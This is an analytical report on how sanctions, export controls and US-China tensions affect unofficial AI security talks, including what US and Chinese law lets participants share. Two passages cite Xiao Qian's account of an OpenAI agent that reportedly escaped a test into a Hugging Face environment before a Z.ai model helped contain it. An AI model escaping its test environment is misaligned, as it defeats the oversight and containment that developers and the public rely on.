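# How sanctions and bilateral tensions affect unofficial AI security talks between China and the United States

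## What unofficial AI talks are and what counts as a sanction

In unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and security, Chinese and American scholars, scientists, retired officers and former officials discuss matters such as autonomous weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They do not negotiate for their governments. The longest documented series began in October 2019. Since then, Washington has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China and added Chinese firms and institutions to its blacklists, and Beijing has responded with lists of its own.

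Participants often complain that the rivalry holds them back. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024), writing from the Chinese side of that longest series, blamed strategic differences and declining trust for its halting progress. But they also reported that the meetings continued through the worst period in relations. Testing the complaint requires careful use of terms, because "talks" and "sanctions" each cover several different things.

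### Three tracks

Track 1 means official talks between governments. China and the United States held their first Track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments, and that the Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. In public statements afterwards, the United States raised China's misuse of AI, and China criticised US "restrictions and pressures", by which Camp and Bachman think Beijing probably meant export controls.

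Track 2 talks exclude serving officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term in print in 1981, in a co-written article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The article defined Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and was deliberately optimistic, assuming that good will and reasonableness can ease a conflict. By 1987, as Montville recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy*, the idea had become more sober. Track 2 was "in no way a substitute" for official relations, and was meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the bargaining of a formal negotiation.

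The people who run AI talks now expect even less from goodwill. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman described the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

In Track 1.5 talks, which sit between the two, private experts meet serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), this lets officials go beyond their talking points and try out ideas before they enter the policy process, and it keeps a channel open if official talks collapse. A USIP delegation to Beijing in 2013, for instance, included Pentagon and State Department officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that a Beijing meeting in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, drew Chinese government agencies and local authorities. On the American side,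 it names only the Asia Society, a private body.

The line between Track 2 and Track 1.5 is blurred in practice. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* finds the term "Track Two" applied to everyone from complete outsiders to officials "acting in their private capacity". The series that Xiao and Zhu describe calls itself Track 2, but its hosts have invited official observers. The distinction matters because a government can order its serving officials not to attend. The US government has far less control over a retired admiral, though the Chinese government has rather more over a professor at a state university.

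### The main series

Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the United States from 2022 to spring 2024. Little public information exists about most of them. Four series, not all strictly bilateral, are documented publicly in enough detail to follow.

The best documented unofficial dialogue, on AI in national security, pairs the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started it in 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up, recalled why in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, had shown how fast AI was improving,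 there was talk of an arms race in both capitals, and the two governments had hardly any channel for discussing the subject. Norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two powers before others adopted them, so starting with two countries seemed sensible. The group soon found that it lacked shared definitions. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that, for the first terms in their glossary, the teams set their own governments' published definitions side by side rather than trying to write common ones.

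A second group works on military AI in more technical detail. It met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official meeting in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) is the main public account. The article does not name the organiser. It draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior US official. The group had worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and was about to finish proposed standards for testing military AI.

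Those standards very probably became the paper that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised that December. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) does not mention Thailand, but its 22 testing practices come from a Track 2 process with American and Chinese experts. They include standards for investigating serious accidents, which the anonymous official had told DefenseScoop the group was drafting. Indian and European experts also worked on the paper, so the process was not strictly bilateral.

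The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), an American non-profit organisation, has run a series of talks on the digital economy since 2019. The talks cover AI alongside semiconductors and mobile networks, with a focus that is more commercial than military. NCUSCR lists Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, as the American leader and Xu Lin, chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, as the Chinese leader. The series is useful because its members discuss export controls and blacklists, among other topics.

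The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of scientists, started in October 2023 by Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings, the latest in London. The Safe AI Forum organises them with local partners, such as the Beijing Academy of AI for a 2024 meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS brings leading Chinese and Western researchers together, but it is not a bilateral channel, because participants come from many countries and sign public statements addressed to all states.

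### How a meeting works

The hosts first agree on a topic, a place and a guest list. Xiao and Zhu say that Brookings and CISS settle these together, and the American co-chair, Colin Kahl, said at the 2025 webinar that the teams had stayed consistent over the years. Kahl, a former under secretary of defence for policy, is typical of the American guests, who know how government departments work and still have contacts inside them. Camp and Bachman find that most existing dialogues draw on foreign policy and military circles and include too few people from industry or with technical training.

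Brookings and CISS meet in third countries, sometimes alongside a larger event such as the Munich Security Conference, and they moved to video during the pandemic. NCUSCR has held its in-person rounds in Washington and in Chinese cities, so one team always needs a visa from the other side's government.

Private donors can fund unofficial talks. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian Andrew Forrest, have funded the Brookings series. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, recommends non-partisan funding so that neither Americans nor Chinese suspect bias.

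The talks are off the record, and Shanahan and the anonymous official asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the Thailand meeting was over. Much of the work uses invented cases because there are few real ones. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land", and the players must decide whether to believe that an algorithm did it by mistake. According to the official, the players quickly saw that nobody would believe this. The American side used that result to move the Chinese team from broad principles to the details of testing.

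Afterwards the participants tell their governments what they heard. USIP calls this "transfer" and says it usually happens through confidential briefings and memos. The Thailand team met Pentagon officials before it left and planned to meet them again on its return. The anonymous official also spoke of debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". Brookings and CISS have sent summary reports to government departments, while NCUSCR and its Chinese partner send an agreed text to agencies in both capitals. Spies may also pass information on. The same official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information, and did not mind, because an intelligence report would reach Beijing faster.

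Governments have no obligation to act on these messages. Edelman counts that as a strength because officials can adopt or reject an idea with complete deniability either way.

### What people call sanctions

In everyday use, a sanction is any government measure that restricts dealings with named foreign firms, organizations or people. These measures differ greatly in force.

Financial sanctions are the harshest. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "specially designated nationals". Their assets are blocked and US persons generally may not deal with them, according to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*. A narrower list, the NS-CMIC list, restricts American investment in certain Chinese companies.

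The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports. Under the rules of the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), nobody may send a listed party the items specified in its entry without a licence. The list can name research institutions and individuals as well as businesses, which is why it matters to talks that universities host. Some listings are more restrictive than others because each has its own licence requirement.

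Chip export controls depend on the product and its destination, so sending certain advanced AI chips to China requires a licence whether or not the buyer is on any list. Calling these controls sanctions stretches the word, but they are central to the dispute over AI. They also keep changing. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power.

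The 1260H list, named after a section of a US defence law, identifies companies that the Defense Department links to China's military. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) explains that a listing does not freeze assets or block exports, and that for years it was mainly an embarrassment. Procurement bans have since given it some force. From 30 June 2026 the department may not contract directly with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers. Many multinationals go further than the law requires and drop listed partners to be safe.

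China has counterparts to most of these. Foreign companies on its export control list cannot receive Chinese dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) unless the commerce ministry approves an exception. Its unreliable entity list bars foreign organisations from trading with or investing in China, and sometimes from other cooperation. In June 2026 the finance ministry also banned Chinese public bodies from buying the products of 46 US companies, but exempted goods from American-owned firms established in China. Geopolitechs judged the direct cost small, because most of the 46 were defence contractors with little to sell there.

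Visa refusals, like tariffs, are part of the wider bilateral tension rather than sanctions, but a refusal keeps a person out of a meeting on American soil more surely than being on most of the lists above. In NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), both teams asked Washington to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars of semiconductors and AI and to avoid unjustified refusals.

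### What the claim could mean

The claim that sanctions damage unofficial talks can mean any of three things. The strongest version is that sanctions end the talks, because hosts cancel and nobody sends new invitations. A weaker version is that the meetings continue, but some people stop coming and the rest say less. A third is that experts reach the same understandings as before, but their governments decline to act on them. If a series meets again after sanctions, the first version is false for that series, but we learn almost nothing about the other two.

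The continuity of a series has four parts, which can change independently: whether it keeps meeting, keeps the same participants, stays candid and still reaches officials. The NCUSCR series has kept meeting since 2019, but its Chinese partner has changed from a cybersecurity forum to the Green Fund, which has held the role since 2022. Counting rounds would miss a change like this, which may have nothing to do with sanctions.

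Dates and places are fairly easy to establish, and delegation lists sometimes are. Candour is much harder to establish, because the rule that protects frank speech also hides it from outsiders, who hear only the occasional anecdote. The anonymous official told DefenseScoop of a Chinese participant who proposed a 75 per cent safety level for weapons and said, perhaps as a joke, that a failure would mean one dead American. The exchange was unpleasant but candid, and no agreed statement would record it.

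Participants are proudest of reaching officials, but it is hard to tell how much credit the talks deserve for official decisions. The Brookings and CISS teams had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024. Kahl presented this as a point of pride for the dialogue. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly pressed China to follow. The unofficial talks may well have made it easier for Beijing to agree, but the order of events is equally consistent with ordinary diplomacy.

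## Why sanctions might close unofficial talks, and why they might not

Governments design almost all of these restrictions to stop goods, money and contracts. Few of them, apart from visa refusals, directly affect meetings. If a sanction harms unofficial talks, it does so mainly by influencing whether a ministry approves a trip and whether an expert thinks the trip is worth the trouble. There are reasonable arguments for expecting those decisions to go either way.

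### How a restriction could do harm

Chinese experts at state universities and large companies need at least tacit approval to discuss security with Americans. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a 2024 Project Syndicate essay by Karman Lucero, describes how little freedom they have had since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. Developers and academics still argue constantly among themselves, Lucero writes, but few dare to contradict national policy. If Beijing wanted to show displeasure at a new blacklist, it could let approvals lapse, and outsiders would never see an order. Conversely, Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that official talks were valuable partly because they amount to a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He meant talks between governments, but the same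 signal would presumably reassure Chinese academics considering unofficial ones.

People with permission to take part may still stay at home to protect their careers. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers should not have to fear political, regulatory or reputational trouble for themselves or their employers, or difficulty with later travel, because they joined a technical discussion (Xiao, 2026). She gives no cases. Americans have similar worries, and Lucero found US investors and technology companies increasingly hesitant to be seen working with Chinese partners. Apart from any legal exposure, a listing makes the problem worse because it gives critics an official document to cite.

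Grievances can also take over the agenda. The usual example is the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account. But the Chinese delegation was not all diplomats, and Ryan Hass, a former US official, told the Brookings podcast that the meeting was "shambolic" because nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork. Diplomats also have to deliver their government's complaints. Retired officials meeting privately have less reason to do so, though any time they spend on export controls still leaves less for testing standards.

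After enough restrictions, any proposal for restraint starts to look like another restriction. Lucero reports that many Chinese specialists saw the American wish to discuss AI risks separately from export controls as disingenuous, or as "a gambit to lock China into second place". The risks seemed distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review noted a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another means of containment. In May 2026 a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, urged Washington to tighten chip controls and also supported safety talks with Chinese experts. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, focused mainly on the call for tighter controls in an article titled *Anthropic's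 Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

Americans are just as suspicious. McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get hold of technology. Suspicion may do more damage than absences, because it can make a meeting unproductive even when everyone attends. If one side proposes sharing methods for testing dangerous models, the other may take this as a request for its secrets or an attempt to slow it down.

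### Why talks might survive, or multiply

The danger of AI accidents gives both sides a reason to meet. Xiao's September essay describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. She fears that a distrustful government, short of time and information, would mistake an accident like this for an attack. When relations are worse, that mistake could do more harm, and it becomes more useful to know someone on the other side who can explain what happened.

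Governments may also have a self-interested reason to keep talking. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. A government is likely to want this information more when it is nervous.

Private channels may also matter more when official ones stop. Xiao and Zhu argued in 2024 that unofficial talks can keep communication open when diplomacy falters, and the programme notes for CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) suggest that keeping a channel open may itself reduce risk. After Geneva, the two governments went more than two years without another official AI meeting, which left a gap for unofficial talks to fill. But a private channel is useful to a government only if its officials listen, and they may listen less after their government has broken off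 its own talks. The series would then continue but gradually stop reaching officials.

A government that wants relief from restrictions has a reason to keep talking. According to Lawfare, Beijing criticises American trade restrictions, partly for an audience at home, and uses economic meetings to find out what Washington plans next. Chinese policymakers eagerly sought a working group on export controls when Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, visited in August 2023. But this motive also fills agendas with complaints, and it may not last. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, says that Chinese authorities already prefer weaker chips from domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, to permanent dependence on the United States.

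### Xiao Qian on trust

*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, an essay published in March (Xiao, 2026), makes the fullest argument that distrust is the main obstacle. Xiao recalls that for much of the past decade, Chinese and American researchers went to the same conferences, and companies competed and collaborated in a fairly open market. Early principles such as "meaningful human control" came out of that contact. Washington at first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then came to see it as central to national competition, and finally made it a national security priority. Xiao calls this "securitization" and considers it a structural change, not a passing tactic. She says little about what China did in those years to alarm Washington.

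The result is what she calls a "trust deficit". She argues that trust between states depends more on institutions and structures than on feelings. Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a systemic challenge, while Chinese observers see American rules and alliances as an effort to contain them. AI adds to the distrust because the systems are opaque and change quickly, so it is hard to verify a rival's intentions or judge how dangerous its systems are. The two countries share fears, including loss of control over military AI, misuse of generative models and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But these fears seldom lead to practical cooperation, because before joining a common project each country asks, "Does it advantage the other side?"

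Xiao then writes that in Western security practice, trust is a product of cooperation, and states build it gradually through rules, mechanisms and transparency. Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation, so formal cooperation in a sensitive field can look riskier than doing nothing when distrust is deep. If she is right, an American participant may take a new blacklist as a reason to meet more often, while a Chinese counterpart may conclude that the basis for meeting has gone.

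She still supports cooperating now, because AI failures cross borders whether or not governments trust each other, and she thinks "strategic mutual trust" is unrealistic at present. She proposes exchanging information about accidents, agreeing on baseline safety principles for high-risk uses, discussing misuse at a technical level, opening crisis channels and sending risk warnings through international bodies. These steps are meant to "reduce the probability of miscalculation" rather than establish trust.

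The contrast between Chinese and Western practice is a broad generalisation, and Xiao offers no cases to support it. Her own series of talks does not fit it well, since it kept meeting twice a year when relations were at their lowest. The precondition may apply only to "institutionalized cooperation", the phrase she uses, and not to conversation. If so, experts would still meet and agree on a text despite the distrust, but Beijing would not act on it.

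### The security dilemma

Xiao also cites the political scientist John Herz. In her paraphrase, countries that stop cooperating out of fear often make everyone less secure. The "security dilemma" that Herz named in 1950 starts earlier, when a state arms because it cannot be sure that others will leave it alone and no higher authority will protect it. Its neighbours cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Even though none of them wanted a war, the first state has spent a great deal and is no safer.

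The chip dispute can follow the same course. Washington restricts exports to protect its lead and sees the restrictions as defensive. Beijing sees them as containment and builds up its own chip industry, which Washington then takes as proof of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether China is racing now, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted that narrative almost entirely by themselves.

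Talks can help with one part of the dilemma, uncertainty about intentions. A Chinese expert who explains convincingly why a laboratory is building a system gives Americans a better basis for planning than the worst case. But a government planning to deceive would also send reassuring experts.

McGuire would also deny that there is much misunderstanding to clear up. In his account, Beijing wants to close the gap, and the smaller the gap, the better China could use AI to threaten the United States. If he is right, the two countries have a conflict of interest, and better information would only confirm it. Much of the disagreement about talks is over whether the two countries misunderstand each other or have conflicting interests.

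### Whether shared interest is enough

R. David Edelman's remark about "mutual interest" reflects the view that talks don't require trust. Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 talks at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has some evidence that this interest has grown. Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his own company's. Both governments want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, whether or not they trust each other.

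Agreements to limit AI are harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they require at least enough trust for the major powers to accept a system for checking on each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies less on trust and more on checking. Rivals monitored each other intensively under the START nuclear treaties, and the paper suggests that cryptographic methods could allow remote monitoring of AI without exposing secrets. McGuire thinks nobody could verify an AI agreement with China.

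How much trust the parties need depends on what they stand to lose. They risk little in a private conversation, because they can hold things back and their governments can disown the talks. Reporting an accident is riskier because it reveals a weakness, and a country that limits its own models loses badly if the other cheats. Shared interest is probably enough for private conversation but probably not for limits on models. Edelman and Xiao may therefore both be right, since he explains why the meetings happen and she mostly explains why so little follows from them.

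### Whether to trade restrictions for talks

Supporters of tighter controls reject the idea that Washington should relax them for the sake of dialogue. McGuire argues that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. He would rather widen the gap to 18 or 24 months than loosen controls and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change minds in Beijing. To widen it, he would close the loopholes through which Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American computing power. He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, so he thinks tighter controls would be effective. If China were at least 18 months behind, he argues, it would fear American models, want limits on them, and keep an agreement because it expected Washington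 to catch any cheating. McGuire accepts a dialogue, provided it covers only safety and excludes export controls.

Anthropic likewise argues that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. According to Domino Theory, a news site that surveyed the debate in May 2026, the company reasons that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster and test them less.

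Others fear that Washington makes concessions to get meetings. "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table," wrote Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China, in an article that Larison quotes and attacks. Some evidence supports the complaint. After the Chinese spy balloon incident in February 2023, the State Department delayed export rules for Huawei and sanctions over abuses of Uyghurs, according to Reuters' *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*. Many of the measures were still on hold that May. An internal email that Reuters saw referred to a "symmetric and calibrated response" to the balloon, but The Diplomat (2023) described the delays as an effort to make more communication possible.

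Critics of the controls respond that pressure damages diplomacy. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, quoted in Domino Theory, objects that Anthropic never explains why safety talks would survive tougher restrictions. Larison blames the hardliners' approach for much of the collapse in relations. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls export controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that chip controls alone will not stop China.

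Recent figures support the critics on that last point. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, put the leading Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. McGuire can fairly reply that the controls leak, but his plan requires Washington to close every leak, and he gives little reason to think it can.

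Some people who support talks also oppose trading export controls for them. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the talks entirely. This approach suits unofficial talks best, because their participants have no power to change export controls. Xiao made a smaller request in September, asking governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a dialogue. Washington would only have to delay its sanctions, but the 2023 episode suggests that the delay could drag on.

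### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty people are invited to talks and each attends if they think the value of the talks exceeds the personal downside. In calm times everyone puts the value at 5 and the downside at 2, so all twenty come. Then Washington blacklists the employer of four of them. The added danger raises the value of talking to 7 for everyone, but the downside rises to 12 for those four and to 4 for the other sixteen.

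Participants can also protect themselves by saying less. Suppose that this halves the cost and takes 1.5 off the value.

| Invitees | Value | Cost | Net gain if candid | Net gain if guarded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty, calm times | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Attend and speak freely |
| Sixteen, after the listing | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Attend and say less |
| Four from the listed employer | 7 | 12 | −5 | −0.5 | Stay at home |

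The organisers could truthfully report that 80 per cent of the invitees came, even though those who came said less and the missing four might have been the only ones who build advanced models. Their absence could make the meeting less valuable to the others, but in this example its value would have to halve, from 7 to 3.5, before the remaining sixteen gave up too.

If Beijing refuses to let Chinese invitees travel, they all drop out at once, however much they value the talks.

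### What each route predicts

| Route | What one should observe if it matters |
|---|---|
| Lost permission | One whole side cancels soon after a restriction, probably in several series at once |
| Risk to careers | Meetings continue, but people from listed employers disappear |
| Grievances | The same people come, and export controls take up more of the agenda |
| Suspicion of motives | Safety proposals stall, or shrink to definitions and general principles |
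| Danger | New meetings follow AI incidents and deal with similar risks, even when relations are poor |
| Replacing official talks | Unofficial meetings increase when official ones lapse |
| Hope of relief | Chinese interest rises after new controls and fades if the controls stop mattering |

Comparing the dates of sanctions and meetings can be a misleading way to check these predictions. If governments hold back sanctions when a meeting is near, as Xiao recommends, talks will seem to withstand sanctions better than they do. The prediction about career risk is the hardest to check, because organisers do not publish the names of people who turned down an invitation.

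## What sanctions law forbids and permits at a private meeting

American law lets the organiser of an unofficial meeting invite a researcher from most blacklisted Chinese institutions, pay for their flight and discuss AI policy with them. It restricts some of the technical knowledge that Americans can share. China's counter-lists mostly concern trade too, but since October 2025 Beijing has also banned people in China from cooperating with a few named foreign organisations, including one whose purpose is to hold meetings.

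### When a conversation counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover information as well as goods. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, including spoken information, according to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Pentagon reference page. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending technology out of the United States is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as having gone to the recipient's own country. US permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

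An American who tells a Chinese visitor in Washington how to make a controlled chip may need a licence, just as if they had sent the drawings to Beijing. Meeting in a third country removes the need for an American visa but not for the licence. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, also counts spoken exchanges abroad as releases.

For most Chinese guests, the licence requirement depends on how sensitive the technology is. For guests from organisations on the Entity List, the requirement is usually much broader. *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the ban on unlicensed transfers to listed companies covers even "EAR99" items, which are low-level goods and knowledge not named in any specific control. An American might be free to explain a testing method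 to a professor at an unlisted Beijing university but need a licence to explain it to a researcher at a listed institute.

Two exclusions keep most ordinary discussion outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology that is already available to the public without limits on passing it on, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and firearm files. This includes material on open websites, in libraries and in talks at conferences generally accessible to the interested public. Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Policy opinions, such as views on nuclear command or crisis hotlines, need no exclusion because they contain no information on how to build anything and so are not "technology".

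However, a private meeting cannot count as publication. After the Huawei listing, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body based in New York, told its members that a meeting is open if fees are reasonable, all interested and technically qualified people can attend, and they may take notes (IEEE, 2019). Invitation-only talks fail that test. Participants can repeat published findings at such talks, but the private setting does not legally protect unpublished technical details. Closing a meeting therefore makes frank discussion of engineering legally riskier, even though it helps people speak frankly about policy.

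### How Treasury sanctions differ

If a guest is on the Treasury's list of specially designated nationals, an American host generally cannot pay for a hotel room, offer a fee or provide training without permission. The Entity List has no such effect. IEEE's guidance says a host may pay for the travel, meals and accommodation of a listed company's employees, because the export rules do not regulate those payments.

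Conversation has some protection even under financial sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most of them, exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value. It also exempts information and informational materials, except for export-controlled technology, though Treasury rules generally do not extend this exemption to work an American produces to order for a sanctioned party. A published report is therefore easier to share than a private briefing written for that party.

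The problem rarely arises for AI talks. The Treasury sanctioned no Chinese universities in early October 2025. Most of the Chinese parties it did sanction were companies it accused of supplying Iran's weapons programmes or handling its oil, according to the Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's weekly trade-law bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025).

### The Beijing Academy and Zhipu

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, was the local partner for the March 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to the Entity List effective 25 March 2025, accusing it of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The bureau said BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but gave no examples.

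BAAI's entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including some foreign-made products, and BIS's default is to refuse applications. The entry may last a long time because the committee of government departments that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

BAAI called the decision unjustified. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports its reply that its research is publicly accessible and that it had actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point removes the licence requirement, which depends on what others send to BAAI. At a closed meeting with one of its researchers, an American participant would be in roughly this position:

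| Activity | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Inviting the researcher and paying for travel | Allowed |
| Discussing regulation, red lines or crisis communication | Allowed, if the talk stays off technical know-how |
| Going through a published paper | Allowed |
| Describing fundamental research intended for publication | Generally allowed |
| Explaining a company's confidential testing method | Probably needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
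| Hearing about BAAI's own methods | Allowed, though Chinese law may limit what the researcher can reveal |

BAAI could even help host again. Under IEEE's guidance, employees of listed bodies may join planning meetings, and IEEE may accept sponsorship from the bodies themselves. BAAI was therefore legally free to attend later IDAIS meetings, but it is unclear whether it did. If it did not, the reason could have been the listing, a change of local partner or its own choice.

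The Bureau of Industry and Security added Zhipu (now Z.ai) and several of its affiliates to the list two months before it added BAAI, in a rule also called *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Zhipu's role in unofficial talks is also unclear. It is connected with AI safety through an incident that Xiao Qian described in September 2026, in which one of its open-source models helped contain an escaped OpenAI agent. The listing did not prevent use of that model. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, customers may still buy from listed companies and do business with them.

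Sending information the other way is harder. An American engineer might well need a licence to send Z.ai a confidential technical account of how its model had performed during the incident. Xiao wants the two countries to exchange this sort of information about accidents, but the export rules make it easier to publish a report for the whole world than to send a fuller one privately to the company concerned.

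The Entity List restrictions that apply to BAAI may soon cover more institutions. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to any company at least half-owned by listed bodies, then suspended the change as part of a trade truce. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, an organiser will have to check who owns a guest's employer as well as whether the employer is listed.

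Joint experiments are harder to arrange than joint discussions. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### China's ban on cooperation

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry added 14 foreign organisations to its unreliable entity list. The order, reproduced in the Shenzhen bulletin, imposed the list's usual bans on trade and new investment. It also barred organisations and individuals in China from transactions, cooperation or other activities with the 14, specifically including the transfer of data and sensitive information. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes the measures against the 11 American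 entities listed in April 2025 as bans on trade and new investment.

China's October order could affect talks more directly than an American Entity List entry does, because it restricts whom a scholar may deal with, while the American rule limits what a participant may hand over. The order makes no exception for academic exchange or published information and does not define "cooperation", so a cautious university would probably assume that speaking at a listed body's conference counts.

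Most of the 14 were defence companies, but some supplied information. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, had helped to expose the inner workings of Huawei's AI chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). A Chinese chip specialist can no longer legally supply it with data, even though the firm's findings inform the dispute over export controls, a subject of argument in the talks.

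The listed entity closest to unofficial diplomacy was the Halifax International Security Forum, which hosts a yearly conference in Canada for officials and senior officers (Cash, 2025, *China commerce ministry adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list*). The forum does not run any of the main series of AI talks, and none of the American hosts of those series was among the 14. Still, the listing shows that Beijing is willing to use a trade instrument against an organization whose main work is bringing people together.

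The ministry's reasons could also apply to think tanks. In its published remarks, MOFCOM accused the listed bodies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies and of making "egregious statements concerning China". It did not say which charge applied to Halifax. Many think tanks that host dialogues also publish harsh criticism of Beijing, although the ministry said it used the list against "only a very small number" of foreign entities.

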